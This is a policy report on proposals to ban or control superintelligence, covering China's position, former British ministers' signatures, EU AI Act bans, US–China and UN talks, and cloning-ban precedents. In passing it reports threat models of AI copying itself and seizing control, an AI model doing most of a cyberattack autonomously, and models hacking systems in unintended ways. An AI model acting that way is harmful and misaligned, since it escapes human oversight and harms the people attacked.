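China's official position is that people must stay in control of AI. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that described how AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese officials have described the danger more plainly than Solomon has.

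China's leaders do not conclude that development should stop. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that safety is a condition of going faster, because drivers cannot accelerate with confidence unless they trust the brakes. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said that artificial superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal. The authorities have given no public sign of objecting.

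Andy Burnham's principle of human control is almost identical to China's, so China could probably accept that part of his Manchester Compact without changing its policy. This makes an agreement on human control more realistic, but the principle might require little, since Alibaba could still pursue superintelligence as long as it claimed it could control the result. Canada's "trust but verify" regime would require much more of China, because inspectors would need access to its data centres and Alibaba would have to give up its goal.

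## Why former officials sign what sitting governments avoid

At least 20 former British ministers have signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence, but no member of the British government appears to have done so by May 2026. Fifteen former ministers later asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's ban, and retired American security officials have also called for a prohibition. These names are weak evidence for campaigners' view that governments are moving towards a ban, because serving ministers can't publicly contradict government policy and former ministers don't have to carry it out.

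### Who has signed

ControlAI's May 2026 list names 44 MPs and 44 peers but gives past offices for hardly any of them. Judging by the posts they have held, 20 are former UK ministers. Five of these are the MPs John Whittingdale, Anneliese Dodds, Dawn Butler, Barry Gardiner and Desmond Swayne. The other 15 are peers, from Lord Howell, who joined Margaret Thatcher's cabinet in 1979, to Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister until July 2024. Four more peers served in government only as whips, who organise their party's votes. Lord Butler, who headed the civil service under three prime ministers, also signed.

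| Document | Request | Former ministers and senior officials | Serving ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's UK statement | Binding regulation | 20 former UK ministers, one former head of the civil service | None found in the UK government, one in Northern Ireland |
| Letter of 11 September 2026 | A British ban and an international agreement | 15 former ministers, one former head of the civil service | None reported |
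| Statement on Superintelligence | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Several, mostly American | None reported |

The letter is the best evidence of what former British ministers think about a ban, because the statement asks only for regulation. Stan, citing the Guardian, puts the number of former ministers who signed the letter at 15, about a fifth of the signatories and similar to the share on ControlAI's list. That share may not be unusually high, since prime ministers often give retiring ministers seats in the Lords. A third of the peers on ControlAI's list are former ministers, compared with five of the 44 MPs.

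More than 700 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence when the Future of Life Institute announced it, according to TIME. They included Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser and later ran domestic policy for Joe Biden. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reports that former members of Congress from both parties also signed. Hardin lists Jon Wolfsthal as a special assistant to the president, but Wolfsthal left the White House in January 2017.

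Some serving politicians did sign. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* mentions "several British and European parliamentarians" but no ministers. Similarly, in Canada, all three Liberal MPs who signed ControlAI's call for an international prohibition were former cabinet ministers.

### What collective responsibility explains

British ministers can argue about a policy in private, but once the government has decided on it they must defend it in public or resign. This convention, collective responsibility, covers junior ministers and whips as well as the cabinet. Prime ministers occasionally suspend it, as Harold Wilson did for the 1975 referendum on Europe and David Cameron for the 2016 one.

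The government rejected Sobel's bill on 8 September, so a minister who signed the letter supporting it three days later would have had to resign. Ministers would have left the letter unsigned whether they privately wanted a ban or thought the idea absurd, so the missing signatures are not evidence of what they believe.

No minister is known to have resigned over superintelligence, though ministers have resigned over other policies. Dodds left Keir Starmer's government in February 2025 over cuts to foreign aid, and Lord Hunt, who now wants a moratorium on superintelligence, left Tony Blair's in 2003 over the invasion of Iraq. Any ministers who support a ban don't yet seem to think it is worth resigning over.

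ControlAI's list does include a minister from outside the UK government. Naomi Long became Northern Ireland's justice minister in February 2024, months before ControlAI started asking for signatures. Northern Ireland's ministers come from rival parties that share power, and they often disagree in public. Long is not responsible for AI policy either, so her signature cost her very little. (Some of the Scottish and Welsh signatories may also have become ministers after the elections of May 2026.)

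Collective responsibility can't explain why so few other politicians have signed. Labour backbenchers are free to sign, but only about 8% of them had by May. Members of the US Congress aren't bound by any such convention, yet Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar launched their bill without naming any other supporters in Congress. Politicians who could speak freely must have had other reasons for staying out, such as doubts about the policy, hopes of promotion or a lack of interest.

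Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told TIME that many people already hold the belief and what is missing is "people feeling free to state their beliefs out loud". One signatory, Leo Gao, worked at OpenAI when he signed. Aguirre may be right about AI researchers, but there is no good way to test his claim on sitting ministers.

### What changes when a minister leaves

Viscount Camrose comes closest to a test case, because he dealt with AI both in office and afterwards. In March 2024, as AI minister, he told peers that it was too soon to pass an earlier version of Lord Holmes's bill for an AI regulator. By December 2025 he wanted binding global rules, with "tripwires" for very powerful models, compulsory tests and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

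Camrose no longer had to write those rules or persuade other countries to accept them, which probably made them easier to recommend. But AI had also improved a great deal in 21 months, and his party, the Conservatives, had gone into opposition, so he lost nothing by urging Labour to keep its own promise. These changes happened at about the same time, so his case can't show which mattered most.

Lord Browne changed his position on another dangerous technology after leaving office. As defence secretary, he won a Commons vote in March 2007 to renew Trident, Britain's submarine-based nuclear weapons. Six years later, he publicly questioned whether Britain still needed a Trident submarine on patrol at all times. No new weapon had appeared in between, so his case is better evidence that leaving office itself lets people reconsider, although the financial crisis had made Trident harder to afford.

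A former minister can also propose a policy without having to carry out its hardest parts. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt says Britain need not "sacrifice growth by imposing sweeping regulations" and could regulate only the most powerful models. He points to the country's role in negotiating treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and on landmines. A serving minister who proposed this would have to tell the Treasury how much investment Britain might lose and deal with an American president who opposes international controls.

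Not all former officials become campaigners after leaving office. In a speech in October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but said that Britain would not rush to regulate it. He later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* warned of a "reasonable concern" that he could be seen to offer the company unfair access and influence. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise on specific UK policy matters.

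Two other senior ministers from the 2010s have worked for AI developers. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, spent more than six years at Meta, and George Osborne, the former chancellor, joined OpenAI. Counting only those who sign statements therefore exaggerates former officials' overall support for a ban.

### Do former officials know something the public doesn't?

Secret intelligence is unlikely to explain why most of the former officials signed, even though Mullen, Browne and Rice all had access to it. Browne left the defence ministry in 2008 and Mullen retired in 2011, long before modern chatbots existed. Only six of the 20 former ministers on ControlAI's list held office after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and of those six, only Camrose and Whittingdale worked in the technology department.

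Former officials who argue from national security mostly cite public evidence. According to Hansard, Baroness Foster, the former first minister of Northern Ireland, accused the government of a "wait and see" approach in the January debate on a moratorium. She told peers she had read about a Chinese state-sponsored cyberattack in which one of Anthropic's models did 80% to 90% of the work autonomously. Anthropic had published that estimate, so her time in office put her in no better position to assess it than any other reader.

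Former officials' experience may still be useful, because people who have planned for wars and terrorist attacks are used to taking unlikely disasters seriously. Wolfsthal, who worked on nuclear arms control, wrote when he signed that nobody should release such a technology until its developers know that it "cannot escape human control". That rule is sensible for something that could kill millions of people, but it doesn't help determine whether superintelligence is close or whether anyone can control it.

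Geoffrey Irving's view is better evidence on both questions. He was chief scientist of the AI Security Institute until recently, and Sobel cites him in PoliticsHome as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. Irving is only one expert, but his knowledge is recent and technical, unlike that of most of the retired politicians.

### Whom the campaigners approach

ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, so it was always likely to sign up more former ministers than serving ones. lgonza found no recorded meetings between the group and the technology department's ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Even without collective responsibility, most ministers would never have had a briefing at which ControlAI asked them to sign.

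The group also features its former ministers prominently. Four of the six people at the top of its statement page have been ministers, compared with less than a quarter of all the MPs and peers on the list. On its home page, ControlAI introduces Browne as a former defence secretary and Camrose as a former AI minister. Miotti cites Mullen, Rice and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, as evidence of "growing political momentum" for an international ban. This is normal campaigning and doesn't make anyone's signature less sincere, but it may lead readers to think former officials are a larger part of the campaign than they are.

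Some of these people were also unusually willing to break with a government. Dodds and Hunt had resigned over policy. So had Zac Goldsmith, who left Sunak's government in 2023 complaining about its apathy towards the environment, and Steven Guilbeault, who left Mark Carney's cabinet over a pipeline. Politicians who stay in office have generally found it easier to compromise, so even if a government lifted collective responsibility, its ministers would probably be less likely to sign than these four.

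Many former leaders prefer a milder demand. In March 2026 The Elders, an organisation of retired statesmen and stateswomen, published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a joint declaration by former presidents and prime ministers, AI leaders and Nobel Prize winners. Its main request was that governments manage AI urgently, which ministers could accept without agreeing to prohibit anything. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former chair of The Elders, went further by signing the Statement on Superintelligence.

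### A signatory who joined the government

When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, signatories on the backbenches had a chance to become ministers. About 82 ministers took up new roles in his first week, and 24 of them had never served in government, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*.

Michael Wheeler, a Labour MP who became an assistant whip, is the only person on both ControlAI's May list and the list of appointments in the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). His job is now to get colleagues to vote with the government, which could include voting against a proposal like Sobel's. It is unclear whether he has kept his support, withdrawn it or just stopped mentioning it. He could keep it without much difficulty, because the statement asks the government only to fulfil Labour's own manifesto promise,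 but signing the September letter would have been harder.

One appointment is roughly what chance would produce. ControlAI's list included 25 Labour MPs, and about 300 Labour MPs were outside the government before Burnham took over. If he had chosen his 24 newcomers from that group at random, he would have picked about two signatories. The numbers are too small to show whether signing damages a career, particularly since several of the other Labour signatories had already fallen out with the party's leadership.

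### Darren Jones's open letter

Darren Jones was not on ControlAI's May list, but his case shows what a recently departed minister was prepared to ask for. Starmer made him chief secretary to the Treasury in 2024. In September 2025 Jones became chief secretary to the prime minister and chancellor of the duchy of Lancaster, the senior minister in the Cabinet Office. He left when Burnham formed his government.

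About seven weeks later Jones wrote to Burnham, UN secretary-general António Guterres and OECD head Mathias Cormann. According to AJ Bell, he said that views on AI ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" before the companies sold shares, and that governments must step in "either way". This is a weak argument for a treaty on superintelligence, because if the danger were only hype, investors might need protection from misleading claims, but nobody would need a treaty.

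Jones had been free to speak since July but wrote the letter only after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the resignation probably prompted it. However, a serving minister could hardly have published a demand to his own prime minister.

Even when he no longer had to follow the government's line, Jones asked for a treaty to regulate superintelligence, not prohibit it. Collective responsibility may have stopped him from voicing his concerns publicly, but there is no sign that he privately supported a ban.

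### The 2020 letter on nuclear weapons

Former officials have asked governments to join a prohibition before. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans countries that join it from developing, possessing or using nuclear weapons. The countries that already had these weapons stayed out, as did US allies that rely on the American arsenal for protection.

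On 21 September 2020, 56 former presidents, prime ministers, foreign ministers and defence ministers published an open letter urging their countries to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They came from 20 NATO members, Japan and South Korea, and included former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon and two former heads of NATO, Javier Solana and Willy Claes. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, organised the letter. None of the signatories came from NATO's three nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France.

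The treaty took effect in January 2021, after 50 countries ratified it. None of the 22 countries whose former leaders signed the letter has joined, but Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of its members in 2022. No NATO country sent observers to the third meeting, in March 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made European governments much less willing to question nuclear deterrence.

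Solana and Claes had led NATO, which depended on nuclear weapons, and later called for a treaty that NATO's members rejected. Jens Stoltenberg moved in the opposite direction. When he was Norway's prime minister, his government hosted a 2013 conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which helped start the process that produced the treaty. He later argued against the treaty as NATO's secretary-general. The three men's jobs seem to have predicted their public positions better than their experience or character did.

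The comparison with superintelligence is imperfect. Superintelligence should be easier to give up, because no country's defence depends on it yet, whereas joining the treaty would have meant abandoning a decades-old defence policy. But many governments expect AI to make their countries richer, a benefit that nuclear weapons never provided.

Former officials have had more success when a new leader already agreed with them. In January 2007, former US cabinet members Henry Kissinger, George Shultz and William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn called in the Wall Street Journal for a world free of nuclear weapons. Obama adopted that goal as president and negotiated a treaty with Russia that reduced both countries' arsenals. The four men helped make limited cuts respectable, but the United States kept nuclear weapons and the world came no closer to abolishing them.

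### What their signatures say about future policy

A former minister's signature may reassure a backbencher who is thinking of signing. But it is very weak evidence of what the same person would do in office, as Camrose's record suggests, and even weaker evidence of what their successors will do.

Serving politicians have voiced the same fear as former officials. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", as quoted by Miotti, and Burnham has said that humans must always retain control over AI. Neither has proposed a law against superintelligence. Former and serving politicians therefore differ less in how much they worry than in whether they will support a ban, which serving politicians would have to enforce.

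British policy ended up closer to Jones's letter than to the one from 15 former ministers. In November, Burnham announced that Britain would seek an international agreement on controlling AI, without a ban, which is close to what Jones had requested. Jones had recently been responsible for making government policy work, and perhaps asked for something he thought a prime minister could deliver.

A minister's resignation over superintelligence would be stronger evidence than a former official's signature that a government might change its position, because it would show that someone in office was willing to give up their post for the policy. A manifesto promise from a party likely to win power would be stronger still, although such promises can go unkept, as Labour's promise of binding regulation has.

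## What governments have agreed to forbid in AI

Governments have banned particular uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and making fake nude pictures of them. None appears to have banned AI above a certain level of ability, as a prohibition on superintelligence would. The clearest bans are in European Union law, while agreements about more powerful AI mostly commit governments or companies to tests, audits and talks.

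### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the uses of AI that European lawmakers consider unacceptable. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. There are eight, which Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* lists:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques
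- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability
- social scoring, which means treating people badly because of unrelated behaviour or personal traits
- predicting from someone's profile alone whether they will commit a crime
- building face recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately
- reading people's emotions at work or school
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation
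- live face recognition by the police in public places

(The glossary limits the ban on social scoring to public authorities, but the Act covers companies too.)

Some of these bans are narrower than they sound. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* shows that manipulation is illegal only if it materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Lawmakers also wrote exceptions into several of the bans. For example, the police can use live face recognition to find a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack, and employers can use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, explains that where a ban does apply, no assessment, documentation or consent can make the practice lawful.

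EU regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is not far below the 10% in Alex Sobel's British bill.

The EU forbids companies to sell these systems, put them into service or use them, but it does not forbid building them. This makes sense for emotion recognition, which harms nobody until an employer uses it. A ban on superintelligence written this way would have the same gap as Sobel's shutdown amendment, which did not cover models still being tested. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can also still export systems that are illegal in the EU.

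### Intimate images and child abuse material

The EU has since added two bans, which apply from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

National governments asked for these bans, which the European Commission had not included in its proposal to amend the AI Act. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, added the bans to its negotiating position in March 2026, while the European Parliament called for a similar ban on intimate images, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then "nudifier" apps were widely available, and xAI had restricted its chatbot Grok after users got it to undress women in photographs. Lawmakers adopted the final text on 8 July, according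 to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about four months after the Council's request. EDRi thinks they rushed it and ignored an existing procedure for reviewing the list of bans.

These two bans come closer than the others to restricting what a system can do. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that they can apply to a provider even if the system is not intended to make such images, if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A company that sells a general image generator could therefore break the law because of what its customers can make with it. But the ability to make these images is narrow, many systems already have it, and a developer can try to remove it while keeping the rest of the product.

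The British government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 would make it a crime to build, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to produce child abuse material. The government therefore does not object in principle to outlawing the creation of a particular kind of AI.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before.

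The agreement is a political understanding, and the readout mentions no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the agreement more broadly, reporting that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, a phrase that usually includes warning systems and communications. Under the readout's wording, AI could still analyse radar signals and recommend a response to a president who had a few minutes to decide.

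The agreement did not require the United States or China to give anything up. Sullivan said it did not come from concern that either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons.

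Six months before the Lima meeting, American officials had tried to discuss runaway AI with a Chinese delegation in Switzerland. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated the danger as almost theoretical and moved on to US export controls. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". China later accepted a limit on one use of AI, which is very different from limiting how capable its AI may become.

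### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human approval. Countries have discussed rules for these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The convention has five protocols, on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons (Prompt Media, *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026).

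The talks on autonomous weapons seemed to be making progress in 2026. On 4 September a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible set of rules, but not on whether they should be binding. In October, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

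The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents could block what most members wanted. Negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to continue work on a possible instrument until 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). One diplomat who favoured new law told InfoCom that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

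Armies still have to obey the existing laws of war, which require them to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that countries have not agreed on a protocol with specific bans. Even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots would prohibit only autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would restrict the rest.

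In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a director at Amnesty International cites a growing number of reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence often argue that governments should act before superintelligence exists. The Geneva talks support that argument to some extent, since some of the main opponents already make autonomous weapons. However, governments could have been just as reluctant ten years ago.

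### Thresholds, audits and a hotline

Governments came closest to setting a limit on capability at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, including Britain, the United States and Canada, signed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) with the EU, but China did not. According to the law firm Freshfields, the signatories aimed to develop shared risk thresholds and identify when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks". Examples included helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

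The signatories agreed only to work on thresholds, and did not say anyone would have to stop when a model crossed one. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That summit's declaration contained no thresholds, and Britain and the United States refused to sign it for other reasons.

Companies made a stronger promise in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen developers said they would set risk thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional prohibition, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

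The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed with six companies on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. They also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Several of the companies had failed to ensure this over the summer.

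Trump considers the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord names no common auditor and prescribes no test method, so each company can choose its own auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could follow every step and still build superintelligence. The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

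Four days before the accord, the United States and China had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". The American name follows Trump's renaming of AI and does not mean that the talks are about machines that surpass people.

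The US and China are committed only to exchanging views and setting up the AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects them to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They scheduled their next exchange for November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

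### How the measures compare

The table groups the EU's ten bans by subject. The last column is an estimate based on who sells each product, because nobody appears to have measured the losses.

| Measure | What it limits | Does the thing exist? | Binding? | Who loses money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people | Use | Yes, though some techniques are speculative | Yes | Predatory apps and advertisers |
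| EU: social scoring | Use | Partly | Yes | Probably few companies |
| EU: crime prediction and live face recognition by police | Use | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Sellers of police software |
| EU: scraped face databases, emotion reading, biometric sorting | Use | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Face search and emotion recognition companies |
| EU: intimate images and child abuse material | Use and a narrow capability | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2026 | Nudifier apps, and image generators that need better filters |
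| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons | Use | Possible to build, but not known to exist | No | Nobody |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Use, if countries agree | Yes | No new rules yet | Arms makers, if countries agree |
| Seoul thresholds | Capability | Mostly not in 2024 | No | Nobody so far |
| White House Accord | Behaviour, such as unintended hacking | Yes | No | Signatories, which pay for audits |
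| US–China dialogue | Nothing | Not applicable | No | Nobody |

All the binding bans restrict what companies and public authorities may do with AI, and nearly all concern products that already exist. The measures that deal with dangerous capabilities or with AI escaping control are voluntary, and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact may be voluntary too. Under the binding bans, leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Google may have to pay for better filters, but they can continue their main business of training more capable models.

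The pattern is fairly consistent, but five of the ten rows come from a single European law, so they are not independent decisions. The voluntary measures are also recent, and some could become law.

### Did any government answer the Global Call?

In September 2025, a group of scientists, former leaders and campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. No national government appears to have formally answered it. Its supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers, but they signed as individuals. The closest thing to a reply was a UN statement on AI a year later, which Finland and Norway initiated and Mark Carney joined. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the statement did not suggest slowing AI down. Days later, Singapore's foreign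 minister proposed a UN convention on safeguards but said it was "too late to call for a halt", according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*.

### Has any state banned a capability before anyone had it?

A search found no national law that forbids an AI capability nobody has yet achieved. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is partly aimed at future technology, since the Act's preamble mentions brain–machine interfaces, which cannot yet control people's choices in the way lawmakers feared. But the ban applies to using such a system to cause harm, so a laboratory could still develop one. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood, but these limit a machine's legal status rather than its capabilities.

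Outside AI, campaigners sometimes cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a ban that came before the weapon. It came before armies had used such lasers widely, but a Chinese company was already offering one for sale and the United States had been developing its own. The protocol bans using and transferring the lasers, but not making them.

A 1977 convention on environmental warfare prohibits the hostile use of techniques that could cause earthquakes or tidal waves. No country knew how to cause either, so governments lost nothing by agreeing, and they can still research such techniques.

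The Biological Weapons Convention goes further because it forbids development. Countries began signing it in 1972, a year before scientists created the first genetically engineered bacterium, and it covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production". It therefore banned engineered weapons that nobody could yet make. The convention is a counter-example to the idea that states only ban what already exists, although it extended a ban on a familiar kind of weapon. The Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. National laws against human reproductive cloning are closer to what campaigners want for superintelligence, because they made it a crime to do something nobody had yet done.

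## National bans on human reproductive cloning as a precedent

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Nobody had cloned a human being, and nobody is known to have done it since, but by 2007 more than 50 countries had made it illegal. Their laws are probably the best precedent for banning superintelligence before it exists. They are also a warning, because politicians who agreed to ban the cloning of babies often failed to agree on a ban that also covered useful research.

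To make Dolly the sheep, scientists replaced the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult cell, which contains nearly all the cell's genes. The egg then grew as if a sperm had fertilised it. The same technique, cell nuclear replacement, can produce a human embryo with two possible uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the embryo in a woman's womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, scientists instead take stem cells from the embryo within days to study or treat disease. Legislators therefore had to choose whether to ban only the placing of cloned embryos in a womb or also their creation.

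### The Council of Europe's protocol

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 40 member states, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, the cloned sheep. Article 1 of the *Additional Protocol on the Prohibition of Cloning Human Beings* (1998) prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". The drafters wrote in the preamble that human cloning "may become a technical possibility", so they knew they were prohibiting it before it could be done. The council called the protocol the first binding international text on the subject, according to The Irish Times' *Protocol on human cloning*.

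Nineteen countries signed the protocol on the first day. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) shows that by November 2025, 24 countries had ratified it and nine others, including France and Italy, had signed without ratifying. The protocol sets up no inspections, and any country can leave it with a few months' notice.

Britain never signed the protocol, although its government strongly opposed reproductive cloning. Only countries that have signed the Council's wider convention on biomedicine can join the protocol, and Article 18 of that convention forbids creating embryos for research, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998* shows. British law allows this research, which is probably why Britain stayed out. The Netherlands signed but declared that "human being" meant only someone who had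 been born, which left its scientists free to work on cloned embryos.

### A gap in British law

Parliament thought it had dealt with cloning in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which banned replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, the method that seemed most likely at the time. The Roslin scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep instead replaced the nucleus of an egg. Their method involves no fertilisation, and the Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". In 1997 a barrister advised the government that judges would look at the Act's purpose rather than its exact words. On that view, nobody could legally clone a human embryo without a licence from the fertility regulator, which had decided never to license a cloned pregnancy.

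The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all destruction of embryos, challenged this interpretation. On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Crane, read the definition literally and ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. Anyone in Britain could then clone an embryo and use it to start a pregnancy without a licence. Mayor's *UK legislation planned to outlaw human reproductive cloning* reported that the ruling surprised ministers and research bodies.

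Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the peer who asked for a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, introduced the emergency bill as a health minister on 21 November. The Lords passed it on 26 November and the Commons three days later, and it became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. Ministers justified the speed by citing people from overseas who had said they would come to Britain to clone a baby, the best known being the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori. The day before the Lords debate, an American company had also announced that it had cloned human embryos.

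Lynne Jones, a Labour MP, disputed that there was an emergency. She wrote in *Topical Issue, week ending 30 November 2001* that there was "no imminent threat" of cloned babies. She would have preferred a wider definition of an embryo, which would also have brought research cloning back under the regulator.

### One offence in one sentence

Under the UK's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, the only offence was placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. In England and Wales, no case could begin without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. The offence applied to the person who placed the embryo, and the woman was not automatically liable.

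The Act mentions cloning only in its title and names no technique. Hazel Blears, the minister who took the bill through the Commons, said this would cover methods that people currently thought "unachievable or impossible", according to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*. Hunt told peers that a court would need to ask only how the embryo had been created. The 1990 Act required the doctor to have a licence if the embryo came from fertilisation, and nobody could place any other kind of embryo in a woman.

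The critics mostly wanted a broader law. Baroness Knight, a Conservative, pointed out that the bill did not stop scientists from placing a cloned embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting cloned embryos to clinics abroad (Hansard, 2001). She quoted the French president, Jacques Chirac, who had said that banning a practice in one country solved nothing if scientists could do it elsewhere. Ministers went ahead with the bill anyway, although the British government used much the same argument in September 2026 against an emergency power to shut down AI systems.

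Hunt admitted that the bill was not comprehensive and said it should not be. The government hoped that research on cloned embryos would lead to treatments for Parkinson's disease and diabetes, so it did not want to ban that research. Both Houses had approved this policy by large majorities earlier in the year. Because the bill did not restrict research, people who disagreed about research could still vote for it.

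### How Britain replaced the Act

The Court of Appeal closed the gap in the law anyway on 18 January 2002, about six weeks after the Act took effect, by unanimously overturning the ruling, according to Hansard (2002). According to Dyer's *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos*, the judges said they could "strain" the wording of a statute to achieve Parliament's purpose. The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in 2003. The regulator had therefore had the power to refuse a licence all along, although a criminal offence is harder to undo than a regulator's policy.

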